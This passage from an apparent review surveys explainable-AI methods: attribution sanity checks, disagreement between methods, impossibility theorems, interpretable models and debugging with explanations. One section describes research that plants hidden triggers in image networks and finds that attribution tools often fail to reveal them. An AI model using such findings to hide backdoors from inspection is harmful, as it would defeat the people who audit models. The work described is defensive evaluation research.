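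Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, both methods still showed the outline of a bird and ranked pixels similarly by size of attribution. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when the researchers counted positive and negative attributions separately, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces strikingly similar images, so people who judge these maps by eye may be responding to the photograph rather than the model.

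Passing the weight-randomization test proves little, since a program that used the weights to draw random dots would pass too. It has nevertheless become a first check for new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the maps produced by its method, WAM, change as the weights become random, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for an image model designed to be interpretable patch by patch. In both cases, the developers tested their own work.

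### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

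Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement between explanations. Suppose one explanation of a refusal lists income (−), debt (−), late payments (−) and age (+), from most to least important, while another lists income (−), late payments (−), postcode (−) and age (−). They share three of their top four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. Income and age hold the same positions in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Income and late payments have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only income matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user chooses. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

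The study applied six explanation methods to several kinds of model. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs scored below 0.1 for rank agreement on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

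The methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful, because they may measure different things, as they did for the refused applicant. In the tabular experiments, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is roughly what one would expect if the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the size of the input or its distance from a baseline.

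Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations that disagreed, and asked which they would rely on. About 33% of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. Of the 14 who had met the problem in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the often-quoted 86% without a principled approach. Choosing by intuition is the most worrying habit, because it favours explanations that seem plausible, which may not describe what the model does.

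*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and still both give misleading explanations.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

A theorem shows why some attributions mislead even when calculated correctly. For example, we can explain the outputs of three models, each with a single input x, at x = 1 against a baseline of x = 0.

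- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises as 3x until x = 0.5, then falls as 2 − x.
- Model C is the larger of x and 1 − x.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. If there is only one feature, its attribution must therefore be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution of x | Output at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
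| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

A and B have the same attribution, even though raising x helps under A and hurts under B. A and C behave identically above 0.5, but C's attribution is zero, which most people would take to mean that x makes no difference.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen for practically any question about a model's behaviour near an input. They assume completeness and linearity, which SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. This extends the example to models with many features. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any way the user might ask about near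 the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably sized neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, meet this condition. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question.

Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "raising x helps" and "raising x hurts", by applying some rule to the attribution. Let specificity be the probability that the rule correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability that it correctly recognises the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is that, for every possible rule,

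specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total than tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always giving the same answer (1 + 0).

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that real networks behave better than the counterexamples. They first consider simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for baselines where the average of xⁿ lies between a half and 1, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions predicted which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes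 did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

The theorem leaves the attributions true. "Going from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1" is correct for both A and B. But the inference people draw from such a statement is invalid, sometimes where a lot is at stake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Model C shows why that doesn't follow.

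### Asking the model directly

Running A and B at x = 1.2 immediately distinguishes them. The theorem does not apply to this test because the user sees how the model behaves at the inputs in question, rather than a single number that combines that behaviour with its behaviour at a distant baseline.

The number of runs needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of x, and the user wants to know whether it ever departs from zero by as much as ε within a range of width δ. A bump of height ε that rises from zero and returns to it must be at least 2ε/L wide. A random query therefore lands on it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n queries find it with probability

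1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find the bump 92% of the time, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The user also has to suspect the watermark first, and an attribution can suggest where to look, though it can't confirm or rule out the suspicion.

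Researchers can also change a network's internal activity directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features of a language model's internal activity, identified by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time). The experiment altered each feature and compared the effect with what the attributions implied. In a linear setting, the correlation for how much a feature matters was 0.26 for both SHAP and integrated gradients. The correlation for whether a feature pushes the output up or down was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar in a setting with a multilayer network, with a correlation of 0.28 for importance and no significant correlation for direction. The paper calls the importance results moderate, but correlations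 of this size leave most of the ordering unexplained.

No method has done well on every test so far.

| Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map change when the weights are random? (Adebayo and colleagues) | Gradient and GradCAM; integrated gradients only if signs count | Guided Backprop, Guided GradCAM |
| Does the attribution predict the effect of changing an input? (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on some tabular data | SHAP and integrated gradients nearly everywhere; all methods on images |
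| Does it predict how much an internal feature matters? (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*) | SHAP and integrated gradients, weakly | |
| Does it predict the direction of that feature's effect? (same experiment) | Weights of a simple linear classifier (correlation 0.41) | SHAP and integrated gradients |

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

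Rudin (2018) thinks that better methods won't solve the problem, as she writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines an explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of what the opaque model does. If it reproduced everything, it would be equivalent to the original, which nobody would then need. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, as Jacovi and Goldberg also argued. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and Rudin argues that people then can't trust either the explanation or the model behind it.

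An explanatory model that matches the original's outputs may still misdescribe how the original works, because it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race was a factor in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A rule that mentions race could therefore predict the scores accurately and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

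The argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to be the whole model is strong against a surrogate model presented as a general account of the original, but much weaker against a narrow claim. A single run of the model can show that "With $1,000 less debt, this application would have succeeded" is exactly true, even though the statement does not reproduce the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a feature matters, provided the change in question is small enough.

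Rudin also questions counterfactuals, but more their usefulness than their truth. The smallest change that would alter the outcome may differ from person to person. People who must combine a score with facts outside the database also can't tell how much to adjust it. For instance, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A transparent model would make the omission obvious.

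### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

If an interpretable model predicts just as well, the case for an opaque one in a courtroom or a bank largely disappears. Rudin maintains that this is the usual situation for tables of meaningful features. Her best-known example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

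With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, this list has similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. She also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones, and one won a prize.

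Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators, but experiments that Krishna and colleagues ran for a different purpose support the same conclusion. Plain logistic regression and a neural network both predicted a defendant's COMPAS risk group with 84% accuracy. On the German credit data, accuracy was 74% for logistic regression, 70% for the neural network, 75% for a random forest and 69% for boosted trees. The credit test set had only 200 people, so these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the more complicated models were worth using.

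Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text, since nobody can write a short list of rules over pixels. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from the training images, and reports that they are nearly as accurate as the opaque networks they derive from. She accepts that building interpretable models takes more expertise and computing time, but thinks a flawed decision in a high-stakes case is much worse.

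Rudin's main proposal is to ban opaque models in certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally good interpretable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that requires the deployer to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Her weaker alternative would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This looks easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove that an equally good interpretable model doesn't exist.

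### Equally good models with different reasons

Rudin explains her optimism with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. When data is limited, many different models often perform about equally well, and a large and varied set of them probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory about why interpretable models turn up so often, not as a guarantee for any given dataset.

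Many different models can fit the same data equally well, which causes trouble for explanations. In a bank's old files, for example, everyone with a stable income might live in the west of the city and everyone else in the east. A model that approves people with stable incomes and a model that approves people from the west would then agree on every file, but a faithful explanation would cite income for the first and district for the second. The models would disagree only about applicants who break the pattern, such as someone with a stable income who lives in the east.

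*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose retraining can produce two equally good models, one that relies mostly on income and one that relies mostly on district. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that doesn't order the two features is incomplete.

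This limits what people can do with an explanation, even if it accurately describes the bank's current model. An applicant who spends a year following its advice may find that the bank has retrained the model and it now decides on other grounds. A developer who treats the explanation as a discovery about borrowers may be describing something that arose by chance in training.

A similar ambiguity arises within a single model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation system whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. A unit that triggers the masculine article in Spanish might detect doctors, which would mean the system infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Every training sentence fits both readings. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations that an experiment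 could refute and that hold up on unfamiliar inputs, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

### Language models with built-in explanations

Interpretable models used to mean small ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present an attempt to change that from the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, and its training includes labels for over 33,000 concepts that people can recognise. Just before the model chooses a word, its internal activity passes through a layer that expresses the score of each candidate word y as a sum:

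score(y) = Σ contribution of concept c to y + remainder.

The sum is exact because the model computes its scores this way. The model is also regularly trained to restore hidden words, so a blank is a normal input. This avoids the problem that makes deletion tests unreliable on ordinary models.

Madsen and colleagues report that the extra layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power. The finished model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own measurements, and the comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, since those models also had more training.

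They see the Rashomon problem as a further reason to build explanations into the model, because equally accurate models can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. They propose fixing the list of concepts and the meaning of a blank in advance, so that every training run produces explanations in the same terms. Two models could still have different reasons for their predictions, but the difference would be easier to notice.

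Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers specified questions about words, concepts and training data. It doesn't explain individual neurons and attention heads, and they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept labels can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's reported contribution to the output would be exactly right, but an auditor looking for gender in the list of concepts would see only "sports".

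## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

The main users of explanation methods are engineers looking for faults in their own models, according to a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey and argues that researchers should judge explanations by the repairs they make possible.

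Debugging involves three tasks: confirming a suspected fault, discovering an unknown one, and repairing the model. A method that helps with one may be useless for another. Suppose a developer at a bank hears that its credit model marks down applicants from one district. She knows what to look for, so she can try to confirm the report. If nobody had mentioned the district, she would have to discover the problem among everything else that might be wrong. Either way, she then has to repair the model without making its other decisions worse.

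### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, deliberately built a faulty classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

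The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no group that looked twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of this large change. Nearly half the students had already worked out the fault from the predictions alone.

A less famous example from the same paper is better evidence that explanations help people find faults, because nobody planted this one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Many researchers had published classifiers for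 this task without noticing the problem. In an earlier study by another group, people had missed it even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

One explanation may not show the fault, and developers don't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose a few documents whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. A word's importance is √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation of document i. The procedure picks documents one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds new words with the greatest total importance. People with no training in machine learning saw explanations of six documents from each of two classifiers and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at this, and better when the procedure had picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.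 Choosing by test scores on the original messages would have given the wrong answer, because the faulty classifier scored 94.0% on them, against 88.6% for the one trained on cleaned data, but on religious and atheist websites it scored 57.3% against 69.0%.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They found that an image classifier recognised horses more by a copyright tag than by the animal itself. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Since the test pictures had it too, the shortcut improved the test score.

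Lapuschkin and colleagues search for such patterns systematically by computing a saliency map for every image, shrinking the maps and grouping similar ones. They form the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the similarity wᵢⱼ of each pair of maps i and j, and D has the row totals dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ on its diagonal. If the maps formed k groups with no similarity between them, k eigenvalues of L would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers look for a jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones to estimate the number of groups. A person then has to inspect only a few groups, and can easily spot a group of horse pictures whose maps all highlight the same corner.

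*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, found the same kind of shortcut in networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks' saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which were styled differently in the positive and negative collections. The maps also highlighted arrows and notes found in only one source of images, as well as the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19.

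*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar signs in another network. GradCAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, while finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written notes. The study rightly claims only that these highlights may reflect shortcuts.

### Confirming a suspicion

Researchers can test how far to trust such maps by planting a fault and checking whether the maps show it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

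Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map, using structural similarity, which is close to 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The first correct map puts all the importance on the background. The second weights the first by what the method highlights when given the background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against the second map, and they conclude that attributions can reveal this fault. Against the first map, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 against the second map but only 0.075 against the first. How well a method detects the fault therefore depends partly on which map counts as correct.

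The maps did worse with other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. Influence functions, which trace outputs to training data, looked more promising in a small trial. They ranked the training images by how suspect each one was, and finding a mislabelled image meant searching through 11% of them on average.

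Another test gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothes, so someone judging by eye could easily have thought nothing was wrong. But the two networks' rankings of the pixels had a correlation of about 0.001.

Maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network had really learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

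P(network answers class j once the signal is added | it did not answer j before).

They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They then compared saliency maps of tagged images with a map that highlights only the tag. In the dog task, the gradient maps had a similarity to the tag-only map of 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so they pointed to the tag slightly more strongly when the network was ignoring it. On hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps had the higher similarity, as they should, but the gap was small (0.65 against 0.56). For sound networks, the similarity was above 0.4 with all four methods on all three tasks.

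*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) offers some hope that faithfulness tests can identify the methods worth using. The researchers planted a similar correlation and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients beat the plain version both on their faithfulness tests and at highlighting the planted signal. As in the other tests with planted faults, they already knew what the fault was.

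### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images, where a saliency map can't highlight it. The 2022 study therefore also compared the two networks' maps for untagged images. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault. But by their own rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so for most methods the two networks' maps did differ. A developer could use that difference only if she had a sound version of the network to compare with, and in practice she wouldn't.

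None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even in images that contained it. A blur doesn't stand out on a heat map the way an object does. Some real faults are like this too. For example, a network for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

Concept-based methods have a similar limit, because someone has to supply the concept. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes, the concept scores distinguished the faulty network from the sound one, with fewer false alarms than saliency maps. The scores failed to detect the blur even when the researchers supplied it as a concept. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the two networks' scores did not differ significantly.

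In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues tested whether explanation tools could uncover faults planted in an image network. They trained the network to give chosen wrong answers whenever a picture contained one of 12 triggers. Sixteen attribution methods often failed to reveal the triggers, even on pictures that contained them. The researchers also say that such tools have found few previously unknown faults in practice. They attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on a dataset, which limits the search to features already in the data. They instead propose generating new images that show what the network responds to.

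### What people conclude from explanations

Even if a map shows the fault, the developer still has to act on it. In the 2020 study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

Participants firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting models with scrambled weights and models tested on unfamiliar breeds. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 with gradient maps and SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo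 and colleagues suggest that people may depend less on the predictions in tasks where they can't tell the right answer themselves.

The 2022 study repeated the exercise with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. It added a group that saw only predictions, and some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. These were the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
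|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating, so they may have made people more sceptical in general. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model.

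Professionals misread these tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and another popular tool to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 data scientists. The participants tended to overtrust and misuse the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The second tool displayed models simple enough to read directly, so more faithful explanations would not have prevented every mistake.

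### From diagnosis to repair

Text classifiers are the simplest to repair, since a developer can delete a misleading word and retrain. Ribeiro and colleagues asked ten crowd workers to use LIME explanations of the faulty religion classifier to mark words it shouldn't use. They retrained it separately for each worker, showed each new version to five more people and retrained again, then repeated that step once, which produced 250 classifiers. The workers spent under four minutes on each round and removed about 200 words in all. Accuracy improved on the religious and atheist websites, which the workers had never seen. No comparison group chose words without explanations, for example from a list of the words most typical of each class, so we can't tell how much LIME contributed.

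In her lecture slides *Explainable AI*, Stumpf describes an experiment that she, Kulesza and others ran with a comparison group. For half an hour, 77 people improved a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. Forty of them used a version called EluciDebug, which explained its decisions and let people correct its reasoning, and their programs reached 85% accuracy. The other 37 reached 77%, although they labelled 182 messages on average while the EluciDebug group adjusted only 47. The two versions differed in the corrections they allowed as well as in the explanations. The underlying model was also simple enough to explain directly, so the result may not carry over to post-hoc explanations of opaque models.

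A developer can try to fix a large network by changing the internal feature that seems to cause the problem, but Lee and colleagues list several reasons why this often fails. Changing one feature may affect other behaviour, the same change may work on one input and not on a similar one, and several different features may seem to control the same behaviour. In one case, researchers used a model's activity in chats to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also describe a model whose predictions improved significantly after medical experts corrected the concepts it had identified in knee X-rays. The experts could do this because the model's developers had built it to work through named concepts.

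Some results from reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards, are encouraging. Rachum and colleagues describe a study of an agent that played the video game Space Invaders but couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% once they saw counterfactual game states. Another method, LEGIBLE, diagnosed and repaired a driving agent without retraining it, which raised the agent's total reward by up to 273%. Neither study compared several explanation methods on the same faults.

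Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would do this. A language model that can write and run code receives a broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly as it forms and tests ideas about the fault. It then submits a repaired agent, and a separate program that it can't alter calculates

repair score = (performance after repair − broken performance) / (fault-free performance − broken performance),

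with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. Suppose a broken agent earns 20 points and the fault-free version earns 100. If the coding model gets it to 80 with the help of saliency maps, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. If it gets to 68 without any explanation method, that score is 0.60, and the maps receive credit only for the difference of 0.15. Another comparison run gives the coding model a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in fixing it rather than finding it.

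One planned fault makes an agent in a grid world short-sighted. The agent values a reward r that is k steps away at γᵏ × r, and the fault changes γ from 0.99 to 0.3. A 10-point treasure five steps away is then worth 0.02 to the agent, while a 1-point treasure one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent chooses small treasures nearby. With the correct γ, the values would be 9.5 and 0.99.

Rachum and colleagues had no results from EvalXRL when they published its design in August 2026. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. In a study they cite, giving language models ordinary debugging information, a full record of how a program had run, improved their repairs in only two of six settings. They also warn that a method that helps a language model may not help a person, and that faults designed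 by researchers may differ from those in working systems.

### Explanations that leave out the mistakes

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of it that they believe produces a certain ability. To test a circuit, they replace the activity in the rest of the network with other values and check whether the circuit can still do the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether circuits also reproduce the network's mistakes, which a developer wants to understand.

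Zhang and colleagues' main example is GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park, and John gave a bone to". The right answer is Mary, but in 884 of 100,000 test sentences the model rated the wrong name as more likely. When the researchers replaced the activity of the rest of the network with average values, four circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

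Because errors are rare, high overall agreement hides a circuit's failure to reproduce them. One of the four circuits, which researchers had worked out by hand, matches GPT-2 on nearly 99% of all sentences but reproduces only 15.2% of its errors. When GPT-2 chooses the wrong name, this circuit usually chooses the right one, so a developer using it to explain the error would usually be studying a circuit that doesn't make that error.

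The rarity of errors in the data used to find circuits doesn't fully explain why the circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the network's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. Part of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which small changes can tip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, several gaps shrank, but those for GPT-2 remained. There were exceptions, including a circuit for completing code documentation, which reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

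Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing errors by searching for parts of GPT-2 that the hand-made circuit had left out and restoring 63 of them. Each part was an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised that share to 29%.

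The larger circuit also gave a clue to the cause of the errors. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit produced the right name when the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object, such as "bone", with what those heads would have read from "snack". The object shouldn't affect who receives it, so a developer might never have thought to vary it. This evidence comes from one circuit in a small model, and Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

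### What plainer tests can do

A developer who already suspects a fault can usually test for it directly. To calculate the spurious score, for example, a developer adds the tag, runs the network again and counts how many answers change. The same test works for the blur, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to establish which networks were faulty before they judged any explanation. The bank's developer can likewise change the postcode on old applications and see whether the scores change, without a saliency map or a Shapley value.

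Slicing the test data, which means measuring accuracy separately for different groups, is just as simple. Suppose a horse classifier recognises 95% of 200 tagged pictures and 60% of 800 untagged ones. The gap strongly suggests that the classifier relies on the tag, which nobody could tell from the overall accuracy of 67%. But someone has to think of the tag first and record which pictures have it.

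Lee and colleagues describe how researchers found a hidden shortcut in language models that seemed able to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On popular datasets, the models could often give the right answer when shown only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability methods will eventually find such shortcuts without anyone having to guess them first.

Developers can read through a model's mistakes without first guessing what is wrong, and this was enough for 12 of the 27 students in the husky experiment to suspect the shortcut. It fails when the test data contain the same shortcut, because the model then makes few mistakes by relying on it. Data from elsewhere can expose the problem, as the religious and atheist websites did when accuracy fell from 94% to 57%, but they don't show the cause and may contain the same shortcut. *"KAIZEN" method realizing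 implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues for the view that outside data alone aren't enough, and it also used saliency maps to check its model. The maps responded to hazy patches and nodules in the lungs, which is reassuring, but a faulty model can produce a map that looks fine if the image doesn't contain the shortcut.

An explanation is therefore most useful when a model does well on its tests for a reason nobody has thought of. The reason has to be something an explanation can show, such as a word or an object, and the person looking has to know enough to see that it is irrelevant. Most people can tell that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse, but it takes some knowledge of radiology to be suspicious of a highlighted diaphragm.

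## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a model?

A loan officer who can overrule a credit score may hope that an explanation will help him judge whether to believe it, since he can question the score when the reasons don't make sense. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in this way on thousands of people, with mostly disappointing results. Explanations often make people follow a model more, including when it is wrong. They help most clearly when they make the model's answer easy to check.

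### Trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust by asking people how confident they are in a model, and reliance by recording whether people do what it recommends. People can report more trust in a model without relying on it more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the formula of a simple model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who used a more complicated model with its formula hidden. Yet both groups' own estimates were equally far from the model's. The difference in confidence was small, and it didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

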